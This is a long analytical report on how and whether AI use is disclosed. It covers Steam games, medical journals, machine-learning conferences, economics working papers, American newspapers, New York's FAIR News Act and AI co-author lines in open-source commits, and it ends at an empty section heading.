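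Crystal Dynamics faced a backlash over its remake of *Tomb Raider* after making an AI disclosure that Steam may not have required. The game's Steam page stated that AI had helped with early exploration and temporary content, and that humans had "either replaced or refined" any AI-assisted material. Many commenters swore never to play the game. The studio responded that everything in the finished product would be "human-crafted". Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) pointed out that, if so, Steam's rule required no label. The label may have been necessary, though, if "refined" meant that some AI images would remain in the game after an artist had retouched them. Either way, the backlash gives other studios that use AI only for early drafts a good reason not to disclose it.

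A label can also lead a studio to change its game. In 2025, players learned from the Steam page of *Jurassic World Evolution 3* that AI had generated its character portraits. The studio, Frontier Developments, removed them after loud protests, according to ScreenHub's *Steam’s Generative AI disclosure use is reportedly up 800% in 2025*. In the model by Wu and colleagues, a disclosure rule also led some creators to stop using AI.

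### Why studios comply

A successful studio that could lose half its sales by disclosing AI use has a strong reason to hide it. But Valve won't release the game until the studio fills out the form, so hiding AI use requires lying, which some people won't do.

Burton assumed that most studios comply, reasoning that defying the store that provides most of their income is riskier than telling the truth. Whether it is riskier depends on how quickly Valve acts. Suppose a game would earn $100,000 without a label and $47,000 with one. If getting caught meant that Valve removed the game before its first sale, hiding AI use would earn more on average than disclosing it only if the chance of getting caught were below 53 percent. If Valve acted after the first month, the studio would keep most of the money, and deterring it would take a much higher chance of getting caught.

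Players can often act sooner. The Steam Community group *AI Check 2* marks games as "Not-Recommended" if they hide or misdescribe AI content. Another group, *Does This Game Use GenAI?* (2025), appeals to players who notice "a few too many fingers" halfway through a game. Such clues help identify AI-generated art but not code or a well-edited translation, and they become less useful as image generators improve. Players also make mistakes. When some accused the makers of *Shrine's Legacy* of using AI and demanded proof that they hadn't, the studio posted pictures of its code, according to Vice.

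Most studios, though, would lose little money by disclosing AI use. fragwyz estimates that the median game with any reviews earns about $300, so losing half its sales would cost only $150. Disclosure is much more common among games that sell badly. In the Reddit count, 47 percent of 2026 releases with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI use, compared with 14 percent of those with 1,000 or more, as 松本 (2026) reported in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示*. Successful studios may use less AI, or the label may keep games that carry it from succeeding. The same pattern would also appear if the studios with the most to lose were hiding their AI use.

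Steam also limits the penalty by not letting customers filter out labeled games. Many players have asked for such a filter, and the smaller store itch.io introduced one in late 2026. A filter on Steam would make AI games easier to avoid, but it would also increase the penalty for honesty, because it would hide labeled games from those players' searches and miss games whose studios had lied.

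## Scientific journals: compulsory disclosure with little checking

Most leading scientific journals require authors to disclose AI use, but few published papers contain a disclosure. Many journals only state the requirement in their instructions to authors, whereas Valve makes every studio fill out a form. Journals that do ask every author directly can seldom check the answer. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), who included editors and reviewers, often described disclosure as an "honour" system.

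### Three versions of the rule

The simplest form of compulsory disclosure is a written policy. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 top-ranked journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI for writing.

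Some publishers instead ask every author who submits a manuscript whether they used AI. The JAMA Network, a group of 13 American medical journals, has done so since August 2023, and the BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, since April 2024. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) also requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, and has run manuscripts through an AI detector made by Pangram Labs.

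| How journals ask | Papers studied | Period | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy at most journals | 75,172 published papers | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Question to every author (JAMA Network) | About 105,000 submissions | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| Question to every author (BMJ Group) | 25,114 submissions | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Question, plus a detector (AACR) | 7,177 submissions | January to June 2025 | 9% |

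The JAMA Network's AI disclosure rate rose from 1.7 to 6.0 percent over the period, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article. The BMJ Group's rate rose from 4.5 percent in April 2024 to 7.3 percent in October.

The rate for written policies is so low partly because of how He and Bu counted. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals ask for a separate statement before the references, or a note in the cover letter that readers never see. In addition, some of the papers appeared in journals without a policy, or before their journal had adopted one.

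Even so, written policies seem to have had little effect. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in early 2025. He and Bu estimate that by then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. Those signs spread equally fast in journals with and without a policy. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy, and they accounted for about two thirds of the disclosures, roughly the share expected if policies made no difference.

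### Published papers and submissions

The table's first row counts published papers, while the others count submissions, most of which a selective journal never prints. Asking every author may therefore not account for the whole increase in disclosure from 0.1 percent to between 3 and 9 percent. Data from a single journal, *JAMA Network Open*, show how much disclosure rates differ between submissions and published papers.

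*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that 4.1 percent of manuscripts submitted to that journal between September 2023 and May 2025 declared AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,251 articles that the same journal published between January 2022 and March 2025. A search of those articles found that only 15, or 0.2 percent, disclosed using a language model for writing. The journal had no disclosure rule for about half of that period, but even if all 15 appeared after the rule began, the rate under the rule would be only about 0.4 percent.

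Several differences could explain the remaining tenfold gap. Wolfrath and colleagues looked for named AI models and left out uses such as coding, while the submission form covered more. Papers published in early 2025 were often submitted months earlier, when disclosure was rarer. Manuscripts that disclosed AI use were also more likely to be rejected or withdrawn before review, so fewer of them were published. The figures could therefore be very different even if researchers behave the same way under a written policy as under a compulsory question.

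A detector allows a fairer comparison because it can check the same papers whose disclosures are counted. Wolfrath and colleagues found that a commercial detector flagged 195 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, only six of which disclosed AI writing. Some of these flags are probably wrong, because the detector flagged up to 2.2 percent of each month's articles before AI writing tools became popular. But it flagged 11.3 percent in March 2025, and errors at the earlier rate would account for at most a fifth of those.

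The cancer journals provide better evidence, because both figures come from submissions and the detector made fewer errors. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested the detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release and found 40 false positives, or 0.22 percent. It flagged 23 percent of abstracts in 2024 and 36 percent in the first half of 2025. At a 0.22 percent error rate, about 16 of the roughly 2,600 abstracts flagged in 2025 would be false positives.

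Since 9 percent of all submissions in that half-year disclosed AI use, at most a quarter of the flagged ones did. So at least 27 percent of submissions had a flagged abstract and no disclosure. Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes an earlier *Nature* report that also put disclosure at less than 25 percent of authors. Asking about AI use and owning a detector clearly weren't enough to ensure disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale used the detector to measure concealment in manuscripts that authors had already submitted, so it couldn't deter it.

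Banning AI makes honest answers even rarer. When the cancer journals banned AI in peer review in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews fell for a quarter and then started rising again. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, 22.5 percent of reviewers assigned to a strict ban said they had used AI anyway (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* points out that reviewers under a ban can't disclose AI use without admitting that they broke the rules. The JAMA Network's journals tell reviewers not to put manuscripts into AI models, and no more than 0.9 percent of reviewers at any of them disclosed using AI.

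### Rejection and the disclosure penalty

Authors have some reason to fear that AI use will count against them. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected flagged manuscripts before peer review substantially more often than unflagged ones, wherever the authors worked. In 2025 flagged submissions were twice as likely to be rejected at that stage, according to a report quoted on Slashdot.

That difference isn't a disclosure penalty, because most authors of flagged manuscripts had disclosed nothing. Editors may have disliked the writing, or authors with weaker studies may have relied more on AI. If so, staying silent didn't protect them, and disclosing AI use might have done them no further harm. The JAMA Network's figures come closer to measuring a disclosure penalty because they cover manuscripts whose authors did disclose AI use, but those manuscripts may also have been weaker. Their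 authors were more often from countries where English isn't an official language, and editors may have judged them on their English.

Other research suggests that the penalty depends on the paper's quality. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that papers with detected AI text often received lower scores at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. A later summary of that research adds that human reviewers marked down only the weak papers. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts written by humans or by AI, and other experts accepted or rejected the edited versions without knowing their source. The source made no difference to the decisions, so reviewers don't necessarily penalize AI text when they aren't told about it.

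*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI reviewers rate a paper when only its disclosure of AI use changes. Some conferences have begun to use AI reviewers alongside humans. The researchers knew of no such test on human reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced the section on AI use with statements ranging from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI models then rated the versions from 0 to 10, in a total of 23,652 reviews.

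Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any model's ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step, three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings than for "no AI". The largest drop in a rating that a reviewer could give was 0.48 points, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All six models gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything.

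Small drops in rating can still change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4 percent of papers, and had one accepted paper at a time disclose that an AI agent had worked on it. With reviewers that penalized this disclosure, the rejection rate for these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when the same reviewer rated the "no AI" version again. Real conferences combine several reviews and leave the decision to humans, so the effect there could be much smaller.

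The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use, and the wording for agents was blunter than in most real papers. Authors usually write that AI "assisted" or "helped" with experiments, which could describe almost any share of the work. If human reviewers react as these models did, authors can avoid most of the penalty by disclosing AI use but understating how much the AI did.

Human experts may not penalize light editing either. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which machine-learning experts compared versions of research abstracts. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, experts who knew how each version had been written rated all of them higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the human-written version that AI had edited. But these experts weren't deciding whether to accept a paper, and they saw the versions side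 by side, which a reviewer never does.

### Conferences where disclosure is normal

In machine learning, most authors do disclose AI use. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model and encouraged them to do so in a separate section. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found a disclosure in 64 percent of the 19,525 submissions. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology where authors could disclose in the paper or in a checklist, 40 percent of accepted papers had a disclosure. ICLR 2027 made the separate section compulsory. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 randomly drawn submissions and found none in which the authors said they had used no AI.

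These authors have less to fear than most, since their colleagues build and use the same tools. Leaving a compulsory section blank is also more noticeable than ignoring a line in the instructions. But a high disclosure rate doesn't mean that the disclosures are accurate. Ninety-five ICLR 2026 submissions with no authors in common contained an identical three-paragraph statement that AI had only polished the writing. Copying a statement like this satisfies the rule without telling readers much about the paper.

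About 97 percent of the ICLR 2026 disclosures mentioned editing, and only 16 percent mentioned code. A year later, 98 of the 159 classifiable statements that Leysen and colleagues read reported using AI for more than help with writing, and 24 described AI doing research work largely on its own. The two studies sorted the statements differently, and AI use grew in between, so the change may not reflect greater honesty.

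Conferences check for misuse of AI more than for failure to disclose it. In ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026), the organizers explained that they had enforced their rules largely by flagging AI-written reviews and finding references to publications that don't exist. Software searched for invented references, at least three people checked each flagged paper, and papers with confirmed cases were rejected. This process was unlikely to catch an author who used AI heavily but checked the references. The organizers also passed papers with a high proportion of AI text to the senior reviewers who oversee each paper, but they didn't describe comparing those flags with authors' disclosures.

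NeurIPS, a third major machine-learning conference, went further in 2026. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, for substantial AI use. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) notes that the organizers considered authors' declarations as a safeguard alongside the detector. Declaring AI use can protect authors, because a declaration made before a paper is flagged is more believable than an explanation afterwards. But an author whose paper breaks the limit gains nothing by admitting it.

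### What economists disclose

Economists usually circulate their research as working papers before a journal publishes it, and disclosure at that stage is largely voluntary. In *AI and the research assistant*, the economist Johan Fourie examined 56,585 papers from 24 series, up to October 2026. The share disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in the last four months of the sample.

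That is higher than at any of the medical journals, even though those journals require disclosure. This doesn't show that voluntary disclosure works better, because the medical data end in 2024 or 2025, and disclosure was rising there too. Economists may also use AI more for tasks that seem worth mentioning. About four in five of their disclosures report uses such as coding, data work or analysis rather than writing alone, whereas 87 percent of those at the BMJ Group reported using AI to improve the writing.

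A detector that analyzes prose can't show whether AI was used to clean the data. Fourie ran one on the introduction and a body section of each paper. It flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the papers it flagged had disclosed any. A journal that relied on such a detector to enforce disclosure would miss most of the uses that economists report, and could wrongly treat an unflagged paper as free of AI.

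Economists also seem to be working on larger projects when they disclose AI use. Papers with a disclosure credited 0.55 more research assistants than other papers by the same economist, against an average of 0.83, and ran about five pages longer. Papers that disclosed only writing help showed no such difference. If reviewers prefer thorough papers, a simple comparison of acceptance rates could make disclosure look harmless in economics, just as weak manuscripts could make it look harmful in medicine.

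### Sharing the stigma among authors

The decision to disclose is more complicated when a paper has several authors, because readers may not know which of them used AI. In Fourie's model, one author of an AI-assisted paper ran the tool, and each of the n authors is equally likely to have been that person. If the team discloses AI use without naming anyone, readers assign each author a probability of 1/n of having used it. If the team says nothing, readers infer from the silence a probability r that AI was used, so the probability for each author is r/n.

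Suppose that being known as the person who used AI would cost an author s, and that hiding it carries a personal cost b, such as a guilty conscience. Each author's gain from disclosure is then:

b − (s / n) × (1 − r)

Each author's share of the stigma shrinks as the team grows, but the guilt of not disclosing stays the same. If s is 60 and r is one half, a solo author who discloses loses 30 in reputation, while each member of a three-person team loses only 10. If b is 20, the team discloses and the solo author doesn't.

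In the full model, r falls as more teams disclose, as it did in the logo market. Suppose that 60 percent of papers use AI, that s is 60, and that b is spread evenly from 0 to 60 across papers. About 45 percent of solo authors who used AI would then disclose it, compared with about 76 percent of three-person teams. Silence is more reassuring from a team, so a team loses more by disclosing, but sharing the stigma outweighs this.

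The data give the model little support. Solo authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size. That could be because economists who like to write alone are also more open about AI, and the difference did disappear when Fourie compared papers by the same person. But team size then had no detectable effect, whereas the model predicts more disclosure by larger teams. Medical authors don't fit the prediction either. In AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues' study of the BMJ Group, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, submissions with an AI disclosure had slightly fewer authors on average (8.4 versus 8.9).

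Fourie also tested the simpler idea that each author independently has some chance of adding a disclosure. If that chance were 5 percent, 5 percent of solo papers and about 14 percent of three-author papers would include one. The actual increase with team size was far too small to fit this idea.

Shared stigma could still affect disclosure, with another effect of team size offsetting it. A larger team is more likely to include someone who objects to a disclosure, and if every author has to agree, that person can block it. The disclosures also come mostly from a few series, which makes small effects of team size hard to detect.

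### Other reasons for silence

Fear of stigma is a popular explanation for the low rates, and it made the headline of Times Higher Education's article on He and Bu's research, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). He and Bu listed it as one possibility, along with ignorance of the rules and doubt about what they cover. Yusuf and colleagues surveyed 777 researchers for *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, and the reasons for not disclosing included a belief that their own use was appropriate and a sense that using AI had become normal. People who think this way may be breaking a rule without feeling they have anything to hide.

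The rules make it easy not to disclose AI use. Matsubara (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many medical journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not when it checks grammar or spelling. An author who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph's grammar and gets back a smoother paragraph may not know whether to disclose it. In computer science, 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy by 2026. Many of them follow policies set by four major professional societies, none of which specified what details a disclosure must contain.

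Researchers also disagree about which uses of AI need disclosure. *Expectations and Practices* asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Creating synthetic data scored 4.0 and writing or editing code 3.0, while editing a paper for readability was among the few tasks that rarely needed disclosure. Ratings rose when AI did most of the work and fell when humans supervised it closely. In practice, however, authors disclose editing most often. This may be because it is the most common use or because it is the least embarrassing to admit.

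If many authors think editing is too minor to mention, that could explain much of the gap between disclosure rates and surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers say they use AI. It explains less of the gap at the cancer journals. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* found that the same company's detector classed only about 3 percent of human reviews polished with AI as fully AI-generated. Those reviews were about 350 words long, slightly longer than a typical abstract. If the rate is similar for abstracts, light polishing would account for at most about 3 percentage points of the 36 percent flagged in 2025, even if every author had used it. The comparison is rough, because Evanko and Di Natale counted flags differently and couldn't separate generated text from translation or editing, but many of the authors who didn't disclose AI use had probably used it for more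 than light polishing.

The use of AI built into ordinary software is harder to measure. Among BMJ Group authors who disclosed AI use, 12.7 percent named a writing assistant, mostly Grammarly, and others who use such a program may never have thought of it as AI. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that would make disclosure unnecessary for AI embedded in larger systems and optional for editing. Disclosure would be compulsory only when AI is used intentionally and substantially, for example to produce evidence or analysis that affects a study's conclusions. Under such a rule, some authors who now seem to be hiding AI use would have complied.

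A narrower rule would also make the remaining nondisclosure more informative, because authors could no longer say they thought their use was too trivial to disclose. But it would concentrate disclosure on the uses that some AI reviewers penalized and that detectors of AI prose can't identify. Unclear rules therefore probably explain much of the failure to disclose small uses, while fear of a penalty could become more important for large ones.

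Journals could reduce that fear by hiding disclosures from reviewers. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider this for AI reviewers. *Expectations and Practices* recommends hiding disclosures of language help during review, because they can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker and expose the author to a different prejudice. But hiding disclosures would also leave reviewers knowing less about how the research was done, which matters when AI ran experiments that need checking. A journal could send those details to an editor instead, and print the full disclosure after accepting the paper.

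## Newspapers: disclosure left to the publisher

American law doesn't require newspapers to disclose AI use, and the industry has few common standards, so each publisher decides what to tell readers. Newspapers are therefore a better test of voluntary disclosure than Kickstarter, Steam or most scientific journals, which require disclosure. In the summer of 2025, very few newspaper articles that appeared to contain AI writing disclosed it.

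### AI writing in 1,500 newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, the detector the cancer journals also used. Pangram scores a text segment by segment, then labels the whole text human-written, mixed or AI-generated. It flagged 9.1 percent of the articles, about 5 percent as AI-generated and 4 percent as mixed.

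Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, so the detector's accuracy deserves scrutiny. It flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. At that error rate of 0.10 percent, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be wrong. But of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, a rival detector, GPTZero, classed 108 as human. Even if GPTZero was right about all of them, the flagged share would fall only to about 8 percent, provided the mixed labels were correct.

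| Articles published in summer 2025 | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| News in three national papers | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.6% |

Most small newspapers seem to publish little AI writing. Half of those with a circulation below 100,000 had less than 3 percent of their articles flagged, and a minority of heavy users pulled up the average. Rates also varied by owner, from above 15 percent at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media to below 1 percent at Hearst. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at about 28 percent, and war had one of the lowest, at about 4 percent.

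In the three national papers (the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*), opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to be flagged for AI use, mainly because of guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists had almost no flagged articles.

The detector is less reliable for any single article. If it wrongly flags 0.10 percent of human work, about one flag in 90 is wrong across the whole sample, but about one in seven for news in the three national papers, where AI writing is rare. A mixed label doesn't show whether AI tidied a reporter's sentences or wrote whole paragraphs. The AI text may also come from someone the reporter quoted. Among articles with quotations long enough to test, the detector found AI-written quotes in 3.4 percent of those it had classed as human-written, presumably because some people used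 a chatbot to write their press statements.

### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

Russell and colleagues then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any mention of AI. Only seven articles (3.5 percent) disclosed its use.

They also report that 94 percent of the publishers didn't disclose AI use, but this figure seems to describe general policies. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI and two banned it, which together make up 94 percent. The other 12 allowed it. Only seven articles contained a disclosure, so at least five of these 12 papers had published a flagged article without one.

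Some of the other 193 authors may have used AI only for light editing, and a few may not have used it at all. Those explanations are less likely for ten experienced reporters whom Russell and colleagues followed over time. The researchers chose them because each had at least three flagged articles. The detector flagged almost none of the ten reporters' work from before ChatGPT and 40 percent of their work from 2025. None of them disclosed AI use to readers. The researchers emailed those with a public address to ask about it, and nobody replied.

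These reporters lose little by not disclosing. If readers knew the true share, they would put the chance that an unlabeled article used AI at about 9 percent. Disclosure raises that to 100 percent, so a reporter who discloses takes almost the whole penalty. In the logo market, disclosure cost designers only 40 percent of the difference in price, because clients already assumed that 60 percent of silent designers used AI.

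### Whether readers have reason to care

Russell and colleagues checked the facts in 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. One newspaper stated in an article about its own history that it printed five days a week, when it printed two.

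AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain a hallucination. Only five human-written articles contained one, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. The comparison also leaves out mixed articles, which make up more than two fifths of those flagged. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because understaffed newsrooms may both use more AI and check fewer facts.

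A reader can benefit from the warning without knowing the cause. If mixed articles are as accurate as human ones, about 7 percent of all newspaper articles contain a hallucination, compared with 41 percent of those written by AI. This supports the view that the disclosure penalty reflects information and not just prejudice, at least for news. But the 41 percent figure comes almost entirely from articles that didn't disclose AI use. Newsrooms that disclose it may check the results more carefully. If they do, readers who assume a 41 percent risk for a labeled article are judging it too harshly.

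### How readers respond to labeled news

Experiments mostly find that readers trust a news article somewhat less when it has an AI label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read an article about universal basic income, with or without an AI label. The label made the article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

*"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (Toff and Simon, 2025) found that readers trusted articles less when a label attributed them to AI, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate or less fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. These readers are probably also the most likely to pay for a newspaper, so an average across all readers may understate how much a publisher could lose.

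Listing the article's sources largely offset this loss. Mentioning human review seems less effective, judging by *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the small experiment in which detailed disclosures did worse than one-line ones. The detailed versions listed what AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. They lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 points out of 15, but didn't lower trust in political ones. Half of the readers who saw no disclosure were willing to subscribe, compared with only four of the 18 who saw a detailed disclosure that described heavy AI use.

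The experiment can't isolate the effect of human review, because the same statement also described AI's tasks at length. The assurance of human review may have helped a little while the description hurt more. Still, a list of sources could plausibly work better, because readers can look up a source but can't check that an editor really read the article.

Of the 34 readers in this experiment whose answers counted, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it wasn't the best one for the publisher. One said heavy AI use would put them off subscribing because "then I can just get the news myself." Many suggested a short label that opens to show more. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) recommends this kind of design, although the experiment didn't test whether it would reduce trust less than a full statement.

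### Publishers that disclose, and one that declined

Some publishers do disclose AI use. Advance Publications, which owns sites such as cleveland.com, discloses it for weather reports, and the detector flagged 81 percent of its articles on that topic. Audiences accept AI more readily for routine work like this than for investigations or opinion, according to research reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. Advance therefore discloses AI use where audiences probably penalize it least.

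Publishers usually explain disclosure as a way to earn trust. The Northwest Labor Press, a small newspaper that covers unions in Oregon, published its AI policy in November 2026. *How the Labor Press does* (McIntosh, 2026) describes the "overriding goal" as "maintaining credibility and trust". That reasoning may suit its audience, because union members may already be wary of AI, and in earlier research disclosure helped most when readers were suspicious to begin with.

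Ten newsrooms tested disclosures on their own stories for Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. They took part because they wanted to experiment with disclosure, so their openness is weak evidence of how open other publishers are.

A newspaper risks less with a general policy on AI than with a label on each article, because a policy lets it look open without drawing attention to AI in any particular story. A policy also binds the paper very little. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, points out that newsrooms can change their guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them.

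In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the Treasury secretary's bond policy. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Dupré, 2026) reported that readers noticed phrases typical of chatbots and posted results from Pangram's AI detector. Druckenmiller readily confirmed that he had used AI, as he does for everything he writes, and didn't see why it was relevant.

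The *Journal* added no disclosure even then, according to *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026). Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, argued that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. A company spokeswoman said that the newsroom follows different standards. Some of its staff and their union nevertheless worried about the precedent, according to *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026).

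Gigot's test makes some sense for a famous investor, whose readers want his opinion of the bond market more than his prose. It also helps explain why Druckenmiller was so relaxed once exposed. A local reporter's reputation depends on doing the reporting and writing, so the same admission could do far more damage.

Other newspapers took a stricter view. The journalism site Nieman Lab asked 24 of them about AI-written opinion pieces, and none of the editors who replied would accept one (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). Editors who would accept them had good reason not to reply. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers ask outside contributors to declare any AI use when they submit a piece, much as some medical journals do; contributors would then have to lie to hide it.

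### New York's bill

New York could become the first state to require AI labels on news. Its legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026 with support from both parties, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. The *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025) would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. It would cover anything accessible in New York, including broadcasts and podcasts. Courts could fine publishers $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

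The bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. According to the trade site PYMNTS (2026), work with significant human involvement can qualify for copyright, so many mixed articles would need no label. (European law also has an exemption for text under editorial control.) The detector classed about 87 percent of the flagged opinion pieces in the three national papers as mixed, so the bill might barely affect them. For other articles, the exemption could further discourage disclosure. Since only work without copyright would need a label, publishers that added one could be revealing to competitors that the article was free to copy.

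The bill's supporters include the NewsGuild and unions representing writers, actors and directors. Its stated aims include protecting human news workers and informing readers. A disclosure penalty would help protect those workers, because publishers that expect to lose readers over a label have a reason to keep human reporters. Earlier versions also contained direct job protections, but the legislature kept only the labeling rule.

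Publishers' associations and free-speech groups oppose the bill. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the bill would force news organizations to take a position on a public controversy, and that courts could use injunctions to stop publication. Other critics find the bill's term "substantially" too vague to follow, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026).

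Enforcement would also be difficult. If a label cost a publisher $50 in lost readership, a $5,000 fine would deter concealment as long as the chance of paying it was above 1 percent. But the state would have to prove that AI had substantially created a particular article, which a detector can't do reliably. The attorney general could look for proof by using the bill's subpoena power to get a newsroom's drafts and chatbot records, but state officials would then be searching the files of journalists who report on them.

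The news bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on November 4, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), and she has until December 31 to sign or veto it. Later in November she vetoed a bill, passed almost unanimously by the legislature, that would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Hochul objected that it covered artistic and expressive content and might violate free-speech protections, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The news bill is narrower, but it regulates the press, whose speech has stronger constitutional protection than advertising. Hochul has already approved a disclosure rule for AI-generated performers in advertising.

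## Open-source software: crediting AI in code contributions

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes to it. On sites such as GitHub, a contributor does this by sending a pull request, which consists of a written description and one or more saved changes, called commits. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, review the request and decide whether to merge it. Each commit has a short message, which can end with a line crediting an AI tool, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude".

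Reporters and scientists can conceal AI use by doing nothing, but programmers may have to turn off the AI credit that some coding agents add by default.

### Lines that appear by default

Horikawa, Li and colleagues explain in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that each tool handles the line crediting AI differently. Claude Code lets users replace it with any text they like, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn it off. Microsoft changed the default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases of its code editor, Visual Studio Code. People who used the same tool in the same way could therefore leave different records, depending on when they last updated it.

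Whether a commit credits AI probably depends more on the tool's default settings than on the developer's honesty. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025, found mainly by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools. Claude received explicit credit for the work in 80.5 percent of its commits, and Copilot in only 9.0 percent. Some of the Copilot commits only discussed it as a product, but Claude's users are unlikely to have been nine times as open about using AI.

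Explicit credit also rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40 percent of these commits by late 2025. Kraishan interprets this as a change in norms, but the spread of tools that credit themselves in commits would have the same effect. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) looked at projects with written instructions for coding agents and at least one AI-signed commit among their latest 100. In 88 percent of these projects, at least one of those commits carried Claude's signature.

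### What projects require and forbid

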